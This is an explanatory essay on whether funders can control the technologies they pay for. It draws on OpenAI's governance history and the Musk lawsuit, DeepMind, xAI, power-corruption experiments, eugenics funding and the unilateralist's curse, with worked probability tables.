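Funders can try to keep some control by owning equipment, holding patents, sitting on boards, paying in stages or restricting publication. The table compares how well each method preserves that control.

| Lever | What it can stop | When it ends | Against a government demand | Against independent rediscovery | When staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of equipment, materials or data | Use of those particular things | On sale or transfer; for data, also once copies are public | Weak: a state can requisition them | None | The things stay, the know-how goes |
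| Patents and licences | Unlicensed use, in countries where the patent applies | Usually 20 years after filing | Weak: the US government can use the invention and pay for it | Strong for the same invention, none for a different method | Strong: former staff need a licence too |
| Board seats | A company's decisions, if the funder has enough votes | When the funder loses the seats or sells the company | Weak: directors must obey the law | None | None, apart from any contracts the company has with them |
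| Staged payments | The next stage of the work | With the last payment, or when someone else pays | None | None | None over work they do elsewhere |
| Publication terms | Release by people who agreed to them | On the agreed date, or once the result is out | Weak: a state can demand the results or classify them | None | Partial: a duty of secrecy can continue but is hard to enforce |

Owning the Berkeley magnet would not have given the Rockefeller Foundation much more control over it in wartime. Harvard owned its cyclotron, and in 1943 army engineers took it to Los Alamos for work on the bomb and never gave it back, according to The Harvard Crimson.

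A patent is the only one of these levers that binds people who make the same invention independently. But it restrains only companies that obey the law, and an ordinary patent has to explain how the invention works, so others can learn from it. A patent can also come too late. Szilard and Fermi received their reactor patent in 1955, according to the Nuclear Museum, thirteen years after Fermi ran the first reactor. In 1960 the US government paid Goddard's widow and the Guggenheim foundation $1 million for using his patents, but by then it had been building missiles for years.

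Board seats give a funder a say in decisions that nobody foresaw when the money was given, which is why they matter so much in AI companies. They give no control over competitors, and an early investor's seat gives none after the company is sold. Staged payments work well as a means of control when a project has no other source of money. Goddard's work slowed when the Guggenheims stopped paying, whereas Lawrence could turn to the government.

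Publication terms can delay a result, but they put the researchers at a disadvantage. Szilard pointed out in 1940 that young physicists who withheld their results were sacrificing their careers, and he suggested a special fund to compensate them. A private donor could pay for such a fund. Some funders of biology now set conditions on risky experiments before work starts. Terms like these bind only the funder's own grantees, so in 1939 they would have had to cover researchers in Paris as well as New York.

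### After the results are public

Fosdick concluded in 1945 that in the long run there was probably no way to sift good research from bad. He was largely right about basic science, since nobody giving a fellowship to a young physicist in 1925 could have known which discoveries would lead to a weapon. But Breit's committee did sort harmless papers on uranium from dangerous ones in 1940, when the weapon was only a few steps away. A funder has the best chance of preventing misuse after the danger has become visible and before anyone has published the method. That period may be short, and the funder must pay close attention.

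Once research is published, people can ignore the funder's wishes about how it is used. Similarly, once an AI company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who downloads a copy can alter it and remove its safeguards. A funder can still pay for defences or try to persuade the people who now make the decisions. In 1945, after Hiroshima, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $25,000 for a conference on the social implications of the atomic bomb, and from 1946 to 1951 it spent more on the social sciences than on any other division. Research on international relations might make war less likely, but the foundation could no longer withhold anything that a government needed to build a bomb.

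## Whether good intentions survive competition, money and power

A funder's goals may change while they control a technology. The argument from good intentions depends on this not happening, either to funders or to the people they put in charge. Mission drift, an organization's gradual departure from its original purpose, can happen because the work becomes too expensive to continue without investors or because a less careful rival pulls ahead. It can also happen because the people in charge see a chance to get rich, or because they change once they have power.

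OpenAI is a good case to study because a lawsuit has made its founders' private emails and notes public. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether he was right. OpenAI selected and published many of the documents in its own defence, but several embarrass its leaders.

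### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, without having to earn a financial return. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that a few weeks earlier, Altman had proposed requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk already doubted the nonprofit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

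OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion. According to Fortune (2024), Musk donated less than $45 million and everyone else more than $90 million, so the nonprofit received about 13.5% of the pledge. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. OpenAI therefore depended heavily on him. When Musk withheld money during negotiations that year, the investor Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations, according to OpenAI.

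Meanwhile the research was becoming more expensive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the science, told Musk in June 2017 that researchers could now run one very large experiment quickly by combining hundreds of chips. To compete, a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before. In July he asked to expand from 600 specialized chips to 5,000, and guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take up to $10 billion in hardware. By November, Brockman thought OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, slightly more than all the donations in OpenAI's published figures.

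Rivalry added to the pressure on OpenAI's founders, who feared that Google's DeepMind would build AGI first and that its head, Demis Hassabis, could use it to become a dictator. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as a possible reason to change course. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and should not risk destroying the world in a race, but by March 2019 it had a for-profit arm.

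Musk put the cost of competing even higher, telling his former colleagues in December 2018 that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, and by 2022 it was preparing to invest $10 billion more. OpenAI did need billions, but it became a leading developer without raising them as fast as Musk had demanded. People who fear a rival can overestimate how much they have to give up to keep pace.

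### The fight over who would be in charge

By the summer of 2017, Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Musk's later court filing quoted him as wanting an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The fuller call notes, in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), show him discussing how to move from a nonprofit to a company of that kind. He also wanted to keep the nonprofit in some form. On September 15, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the transition.

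The founders then disagreed about control. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen he expected to have a quarter of the influence, and he thought that he and his allies should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed them.

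Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's plan. On September 20 they wrote to him that it could leave him with absolute control of AGI, and that they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". They wanted to work with him, but they worried that he might sincerely plan to share power and then change his mind once the company was close to succeeding, when nobody could stop him.

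The letter also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, whose stated reasons had changed, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. It admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced the senders' own decisions, and was why they hadn't objected to Musk's terms sooner. Such direct evidence of personal gain affecting a charity's leaders is rare. At the 2026 trial Brockman said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The size of the stake shows how much he stood to gain from leaving the nonprofit model, though not that he acted for money.

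Musk had other interests too. OpenAI's leaders say he told them he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, talked about his children controlling AGI, and had OpenAI researchers work on Tesla's self-driving software. But by OpenAI's own account, he repeatedly turned down shares in the for-profit company it eventually created. At the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

Musk replied to the September letter within minutes. He told the senders that they could start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but that he would not be a fool who gave them free money to create a start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk testified that he knew about the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026). OpenAI says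 nobody promised that it would remain a nonprofit forever.

Brockman's journal gives some support to both sides. In November 2017 he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if they changed the structure three months later. Musk's lawyers presented this as proof of a hidden plan. OpenAI says Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever should refuse Musk's demand for a commitment, and that they did refuse. But in the same entry Brockman wrote that they wanted Musk out, and that Musk could correctly complain they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. He added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it.

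Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others declined, and he resigned in February 2018. They sent him the announcement of the new for-profit arm before publishing it in March 2019, and his only comment was that it should make clear he had no financial interest.

### How the profit cap worked

The for-profit arm was a compromise in which investors could earn a return only up to a limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Under the 100-times limit, an investor who put in *I*, and whose stake would otherwise have earned *V*, received the smaller of *V* and 100 × *I*. The table shows the result for an investment of $10 million.

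| What the stake earns | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (10 times) | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion (500 times) | $1 billion | $4 billion |

At the same multiple, Microsoft's $1 billion could have earned $100 billion before the nonprofit received any of the return. Until a company approaches such a limit, its investors want much the same things as investors in any other business. The cap was a plan for sharing very large profits, and it did little to reduce the everyday pressure to make money.

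Musk himself testified that capped investments could be consistent with a charity's mission unless the caps were so high that profits were effectively unlimited, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is". He never gave a number, but the table suggests he was right that the height of the cap matters.

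### What happened when the board used its power

Because the cap was so high, the mission's main protection was the nonprofit board, which could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

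Sutskever, who had also voted to dismiss Altman but changed sides during the crisis, testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. According to The Next Web, Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses described him as dishonest. A law firm that OpenAI hired after his return concluded in 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. Whoever was right about Altman, the board had the legal power to remove him but could not make the decision last, because the staff and Microsoft had too much at stake in the company and the directors needed both to keep it running.

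A year later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the charity would own shares in it without running it. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of its nonprofit governance. Former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to Fortune (2025). Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a normal company, but that OpenAI's mission came first.

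OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in a restructuring that closed in October 2025, which gave them ordinary shares. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one developer might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors. In less than ten years, OpenAI had gone from having no investors to offering them limited returns, and then unlimited ones. High costs and strong rivals helped to justify each step, and the two are hard to separate because a laboratory's costs depend largely on what its rivals spend.

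### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders tried to secure their independence in advance. By the time Google bought the company in 2014, the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google. The agreement was meant to prevent Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own, and under it an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. Outsiders didn't know who sat on that board.

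The founders later asked for more. The options included a partial separation from Google and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Google ended the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla reports that Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

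DeepMind's founders went on asking for independence for years after the sale, and none of this suggests that they had lost their good intentions. But Google already owned the company and paid for its computers. Google may have had good reasons to refuse, since few owners would spend heavily on a subsidiary they couldn't direct. Even if founders keep their good intentions, their organization can drift from them when someone else has the final say.

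Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and registered it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, state law required it to have an outsider assess its progress each year and to publish a report. In May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI gave up this status without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

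The status had not obviously stopped xAI from raising money, since the company disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion while it still had that status. There is also no public explanation of how giving it up would better serve the same purpose. But the duties xAI gave up were light, and Musk had never promised that it would be a charity. He testified that his for-profit companies are socially beneficial. OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The lawyer was paid to discredit Musk, but xAI's history fits the suggestion.

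### Experiments on whether power corrupts

Cases like these can't show whether power changes people, because ambitious people may be the ones who seek power. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. Business students in Switzerland played versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the others must accept it.

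In their first study, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students to be leaders. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190, and the points were worth real money. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 more points and made the followers lose 180. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the losses. The researchers counted leaders as more powerful if they had more followers or more options, and counted both selfish choices as antisocial because they left the group poorer overall.

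| Estimated chance of an antisocial choice | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second study tested whether people would break a standard they had set themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the antisocial option. Each of 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions. After five decisions, 72 of the leaders gained two more followers, and after ten they could also choose the most selfish option. The other 96 had one follower and three options throughout.

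Bendahan and colleagues then looked at the leaders who had rejected the antisocial option beforehand. In the last ten rounds, 46.8% of the low-power leaders never chose it, compared with 19.4% of the high-power leaders. More than half of the low-power leaders therefore broke their own standard at least once without any extra power. The high-power group seems to have been slightly more selfish in the first five rounds, when everyone had the same power. But its behaviour got worse as its power grew, while the other group's hardly changed, so the starting difference can't explain the whole result.

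The students who scored higher on honesty in a personality test made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but greater honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. If that holds outside the laboratory, choosing an honest funder helps at first but does not guarantee how they will behave later. However, Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier experiments that suggest otherwise, in which power made people more selfish mainly when morality was not an important part of how they saw themselves.

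The second study found the same main result as the first, but the same team ran both with similar students, so this is not an independent replication. The evidence that power had a stronger effect on leaders with higher testosterone is weaker. It comes from one study of 168 people, which is not enough to justify choosing a company's directors by their testosterone levels.

It is also unclear how far these experiments measure a change in people's values. The most selfish option tripled the amount a leader could gain by behaving badly. With three followers, each lost only 20 points instead of 60 from the ordinary antisocial choice, which may have made it easier to excuse. Leaders with more power faced greater temptation, or did less visible harm to each person, and might have gone back to sharing fairly if the researchers had taken the power away. This may not matter much to someone who has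 to live with the leader's decisions, since real power usually brings greater temptation too.

It is much harder to judge how well laboratory results apply to an AI company. Leaders in the second study earned $59 on average, and Brockman's stake is worth about 500 million times as much. Larger sums might corrupt people more, but founders also have reputations to protect, their colleagues can resign and courts can read their emails. The students were anonymous and could not be caught. They also knew exactly how much the group lost when they took more, whereas Musk and Altman could each believe that humanity would be safer with him in charge. Someone who believes that can seek power without feeling that he has broken any standard.

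### Changing the plan without abandoning the purpose

OpenAI answers the charge of drift by saying that its mission was to make AGI benefit humanity, and that being a nonprofit was only a means to that. It argues that without investors, it would have had to leave building AGI to others. The change also left its charity with a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026, nearly 1,000 times what donors had given. This answer is reasonable in principle, since a charity that replaces a failing vaccine with a better one hasn't betrayed its donors. But a mission as broad as OpenAI's could justify almost any change, so its leaders' sincerity is not enough to settle whether it has drifted.

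People's stated reason for a change is more credible if they gave it before they stood to gain. Sutskever set out the rising cost of computing in the summer of 2017, well before the 2019 company existed, which supports OpenAI's account. Within weeks, though, he and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return had affected their judgement, so they were probably motivated by both the need to fund computing and the financial return.

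OpenAI needed investors, and investors wanted a return, but that didn't mean the nonprofit had to give up control. After the attorneys general and critics objected, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge and still attracted money. By the time of the trial it was worth $852 billion. This suggests that the 2024 plan to end that control went further than the mission required. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI removed the profit cap at the same time, and investors might have been less willing to accept the nonprofit's control with the cap in place.

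The most convincing evidence that good intentions survive would be a decision that cost the leaders money and gave them no extra power, such as holding back a profitable model because it was unsafe. Sutskever and Brockman came close in 2017 when they refused Musk's terms. They believed that working with him gave them the best chance of success, and they risked losing their main donor. But refusing him also kept control of OpenAI with them and Altman. At the trial Altman said the founders had never thought that one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", a principle that, if right, must also apply to him.

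## How well-meaning funders make harmful decisions

Funders who keep control of a project and still mean well can do harm if they are wrong about what is good. Sometimes most experts make the same mistake, so taking more advice would not help. At other times most people who considered a project would turn it down, but one funder misjudges it and has enough money to go ahead alone. Letting a group decide helps much more against one funder's misjudgment than against a mistake that most experts share.

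### Eugenics in the United States

Eugenics was a movement to change the human population by controlling who had children. Its supporters thought that heredity explained much mental illness, crime and poverty, and that they could reduce suffering by stopping some people from having children. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research organization that Andrew Carnegie had endowed, began supporting the zoologist Charles Davenport in 1902, according to *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020). In that statement, Eric Isaacs, the Institution's president, apologized for what followed.

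In 1910 Mary Harriman, the widow of a railroad magnate, paid to set up the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, with Davenport as director. John D. Rockefeller also contributed, according to The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors*. But Harriman was the main donor, giving more than $500,000 over eight years. She then gave the office and an endowment to the Carnegie Institution, according to *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*.

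Davenport presented eugenics as a better kind of charity. Philanthropy Daily quotes a 1910 booklet in which he complained that donors had spent tens of millions on the weak and the sick, and almost nothing on preventing more such people from being born. He wrote that anyone who gave ten million dollars to eugenics would be "the world's wisest philanthropist". A donor who wanted to prevent suffering could find this appealing.

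The office sent out 257 fieldworkers and collected records from asylums, prisons, schools and hospitals. As Chaney, Marks and Wynter recount in *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’* (2024), the office's committees concluded that "insanity" and "feeblemindedness" were recessive traits, which appear only in children who get a copy of the gene from each parent. Davenport had believed this before the data came in, and the data hardly changed the conclusions.

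There were already good reasons for doubt. In 1895 Jenny Koller, a researcher in Switzerland, compared mental patients with healthy people and found that 59% of the healthy group also had a family history that counted as a "hereditary burden". German critics pointed out that the American researchers had looked only for healthy parents who had an ill child. If the trait were recessive, many parents who carried the gene would have only healthy children, and the researchers would never count them.

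Even if Davenport had been right about the genes, sterilizing patients would have achieved little. If a recessive condition affects 1% of people, and people choose partners without regard to the gene, another 18% carry one copy of it and have no symptoms. These carriers have 90% of all the copies, so sterilizing every patient would leave most of the copies in the population.

The office nevertheless campaigned for laws to sterilize the "unfit" and restrict immigration, and Hudson Institute's *Carnegie’s Midnight Confession* describes it as a highly effective lobby. Indiana had already passed a sterilization law in 1907, but the office's studies gave legislators what looked like scientific proof. Private donors paid for the research and the campaign, but only the states could make sterilization compulsory. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman named Carrie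 Buck, and American states eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people.

The office's work cost very little. According to its own accounts for 1939, the gross cost was slightly over $1 million in 29 years. After subtracting the value of its buildings, archives and endowment, the net cost was $316,472.69, or about $900 a month. According to the same accounts, the Harriman endowment left the Carnegie Institution with very little to pay. This may be one reason the Institution took so long to ask whether the work was any good.

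Hudson Institute's *Uncovering a Foundation’s Central Role in a N.C. Medical School’s Dark Chapter* reports that a Carnegie spokesman later said in defence that eugenics had been "part of mainstream science". Isaacs agrees that mainstream scientists supported it but says there was no excuse, "then or now". The spokesman's point helps to explain the first grants, but it is a poor excuse for the later ones, because statisticians and psychiatrists in Europe and America had criticized the office's main studies when they appeared.

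The Institution did not convene a panel until 1935, when the panel found that the research lacked scientific merit. L. C. Dunn (1935), a Columbia University geneticist on the Institution's advisory committee, wrote to its president that July. He was polite about the office's pioneering collection of family records, but thought that universities and other laboratories could do much the same research. According to DNALC's *James Watson at the former Kaiser Wilhelm Institute*, the University of Heidelberg, by then under Nazi rule, gave an honorary degree in 1936 to Harry Laughlin, who ran the office from day to day. In his acceptance letter, Laughlin gave his title as head of the Carnegie office. The office did not close until the end of 1939, and the Institution had wound down the rest of its eugenics research by 1944.

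### Rockefeller money and German psychiatry

The Rockefeller Foundation began funding the German Institute for Psychiatric Research in Munich in 1926, according to Transatlantic Perspectives' *Rockefeller Foundation*. It was especially interested in using twins to separate the effects of heredity and environment on children. The foundation also paid for the institute's new building, which opened in 1928, according to *Science and Inhumanity* (Seidelman, 2000). In Berlin, it supported a brain research institute and studies of twins. James Loeb, an American-born Jewish philanthropist and former patient of the Munich institute's founder, was another large donor and left the institute $1 million when he died in 1933.

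By then the institute's head was Ernst Rüdin, a psychiatrist who had called for the sterilization of "inferior persons" since early in his career. His own research gave little support for this. *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922-1925 Study "Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity"* (Kösters, Steinberg and colleagues, 2015) examines a manuscript in which he studied the siblings of 661 patients with what doctors now call mood disorders, to test whether the illness followed either of the two simplest patterns of inheritance.

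| Parents | Pattern tested | Children it predicts will become ill | Rüdin's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both healthy | Recessive | 25% | 7.4% |
| One ill | Dominant (one copy of the gene is enough) | 50% | 23.8% |

Rüdin finished the study but never published it. Kösters and colleagues think this was most likely because these figures could not justify the measures he wanted, though he may also have doubted his results. In 1933 he helped draft the Nazi law on compulsory sterilization, and he defended it with an earlier study of schizophrenia that had not proved a pattern of inheritance either. Eminent psychiatrists, including Karl Jaspers and Eugen Bleuler, had objected to his programme because the inheritance was unproven and people had a right to make their own decisions. Under the law, German doctors sterilized between 350,000 and 400,000 people.

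In 1934, after the law had passed, a Rockefeller scholarship sent the British psychiatrist Eliot Slater to study at Rüdin's centre. The Rockefeller Foundation withheld money for Rüdin's family research in 1935, but the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the research organization to which these institutes belonged, kept receiving Rockefeller money until the late 1930s (Sachse, 2009). The executors of Loeb's estate stopped paying in 1940. Losing his American donors did not stop Rüdin, who turned to the SS for support.

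Julius Hallervorden, of the brain research institute, collected the brains of psychiatric patients whom the state had murdered. Otmar von Verschuer, whose early twin studies the Rockefeller Foundation had funded, received blood and body parts of prisoners from Josef Mengele, a camp doctor at Auschwitz. In 1943, the German state's research funder approved the projects that used this material, according to DFG's *Science and scholarship before and during the war*. The foundation neither wanted nor paid for any of this. But it had built up Rüdin's institute when he was already a well-known advocate of sterilization, and the detailed patient records from his studies later helped the state find people to sterilize or kill.

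### The campaign against population growth

After the Second World War, many experts feared that rapid population growth would bring famine to poorer countries. John D. Rockefeller 3rd, the oil magnate's grandson, founded the Population Council in 1952, and the Ford Foundation became another large funder. They paid for research on contraceptives, trained specialists and advised governments. The Council publicly justified this work by citing food and poverty, not heredity, but Frederick Osborn, one of its early leaders, had also led the American Eugenics Society.

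Much of this work gave people contraceptives they wanted. But when a programme's success is measured by the birth rate, officials have a reason to pressure people who want more children. India, whose family planning programme the Ford Foundation had advised for years, set sterilization targets. In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency and suspended civil liberties. Officials withheld pay, permits and housing from people who refused sterilization, and doctors sterilized about eight million people in one year.

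The foundations had not ordered this, and the US government and the World Bank had also pressed India to slow its population growth. The foundations were therefore less directly responsible than the donors to the Eugenics Record Office, who paid for the lobbying itself. Still, they had spent two decades promoting the idea that population growth was an emergency, and had helped build the kind of programme that officials then abused.

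Catholic leaders objected to contraception itself, and many feminists objected to pressure on women. At a United Nations conference in 1974, governments of poorer countries argued that birth rates would fall if poverty fell. Rockefeller himself called for a reappraisal there, but he had no power over what India did the following year. Indian voters voted Gandhi out in 1977. At a 1994 conference in Cairo, governments agreed to put women's health and choices ahead of population targets. Birth rates have since fallen across most of the world, including in many countries that never used force.

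A committee of leading experts would probably have approved the early grants for eugenics and population control. Regular review by critics might have done more good, as the Carnegie panel did when it finally met. A funder can arrange such a review without waiting for a scandal, but some of the reviewers need to be people who doubt the whole idea.

### When one mistaken funder is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported one or two dozen rabbits from England. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

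*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can act without the others. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do something harmful, even if each is just as careful.

Let *V* be the true value of a project to the world, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of *N* funders makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and funds the project if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*.

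If the project is harmful, a funder makes the right decision as long as the error is no bigger than −*V*, because only a bigger one would push the estimate above zero. The probability of this is *F*(−*V*). The project stays unfunded only if all *N* funders get it right, and the probability of that is *F*(−*V*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Therefore:

Probability that someone acts = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

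Suppose the errors are normally distributed and *V* is one standard deviation below zero, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. Then *F*(−*V*) is about 0.84.

| Number of funders who could act | Chance that someone funds the harmful project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The funders in this model are unselfish, and their estimates are unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high. The problem is that the most optimistic funder decides for everyone. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

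The same arithmetic is why having many possible patrons looked attractive for unpopular ideas such as the contraceptive pill. If a project is good, with *V* one standard deviation above zero, a single funder wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, but the chance that five funders acting separately all reject it is about 1 in 10,000. The curse matters most when nobody can undo the harm, as with Austin's rabbits.

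Publishing research is also hard to undo. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might make a bomb possible and decided to tell nobody. When war began, he feared that Germany was working on one and told colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists had made the same discovery, and any one of them could have revealed it.

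In 2018 a Canadian team backed by a small American drug company published a paper reporting that it had recreated horsepox, a virus related to smallpox. The researchers hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine, and their defenders said the paper only showed what was already possible. Critics thought the benefits were small and that publication might help someone bring back smallpox. It isn't clear who was right. But many scientists would have chosen not to do or publish the work, and that made no difference once one team, one company and one journal had decided to go ahead.

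### Deciding as a group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good should become more reluctant to do so, just enough to offset the higher chance that someone will act when many people can.

The simplest remedy is for funders to share their evidence before deciding. If five funders average their estimates, many of their errors cancel out, and the chance of approving the harmful project falls to about 1%. But funders may not know who else is considering a project, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when a scientist is deciding whether to reveal how to make a weapon and can't consult widely.

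A funder who can't consult anyone can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. The funder should reason that their decision matters only if everybody else has said no, in which case they have probably missed something. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where good and harmful projects are equally common and the funders' errors are about as large as the real differences between projects. With two funders, each should back a project only if they estimate its value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold rises to 1. For four funders, this higher threshold cuts the chance that someone backs a particular harmful project from 50% to about 9%, while a project that is good by the same amount still finds a backer about 94% of the time.

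Funders could also agree to follow a decision even if they think it is wrong. Letting one member decide for the group would remove the effect of numbers, even if that member were chosen by height, but nobody would accept that rule. A majority vote is fairer and much more accurate. If they can't vote, each funder can try to predict the result of a vote, or follow a law or custom that already settles the matter. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where they agreed on safety guidelines.

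The table compares some of these rules for five funders. The harmful project is one standard deviation below zero, and the good one is one standard deviation above.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One funder, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| The funders average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
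| Any one funder can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

If every funder has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone, and good projects are blocked as often as harmful ones went ahead when any funder could act alone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution, though national interests explain many of those vetoes. A veto makes sense where a mistake would be catastrophic and a delay would do little harm. It would have been a bad rule for contraceptive research in 1953, when Katharine McCormick was almost alone in wanting to pay for it.

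The outcome of a vote also depends on who takes part. If only those able to carry out a project vote, they are likely to favour it, because people who thought it a bad idea years ago never acquired the staff or equipment. A foundation that has worked on gene drives for ten years, for example, is probably more inclined than most to release one. A two-to-one vote among three funders might also affect millions of people who had no vote.

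### When funders share the same errors

The model assumes funders make mistakes independently, but real funders read the same reports, consult the same professors and hire one another's staff. The next table shows what happens to the harmful project when all five funders share part of their error. "Half" means half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source.

| How much of the error they share | Any one can act | The majority decides |
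|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, since five funders who always agree are no more dangerous than one, but they also remove most of the benefit of voting. Eugenics was close to the bottom row because Harriman, Rockefeller and the trustees of the Carnegie Institution had all accepted much the same story, so a vote among them would have changed nothing.

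Pressure to agree could therefore make a group's decisions worse, because if funders keep their doubts to themselves, their errors become more alike and the vote becomes less useful. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people should "comply in action, defy in thought". This is difficult for anyone who depends on the group for money or a job. Dunn, for example, could criticize the Eugenics Record Office more easily than its own staff could.

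### Is the curse a problem in practice?

The results for separate funders also assume that each takes its estimate at face value. Perfectly rational funders would set a higher bar, as in the example with four funders, and disaster would not necessarily become almost certain as their number grew. Bostrom and colleagues accept this but doubt that many people reason so carefully. Some companies do seem to lower their bids in auctions to avoid the winner's curse. But a company that overpays loses its own money, which gives it a strong incentive to learn, while a foundation that backs a harmful project may lose nothing and never find out about the harm.

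A bigger difficulty for the principle of conformity is that people who act alone have often done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. An essay titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It points out that anyone who wants to act alone already has to overcome habit, loyalty, lack of money and fear of punishment, and argues that a further rule against it would slow progress.

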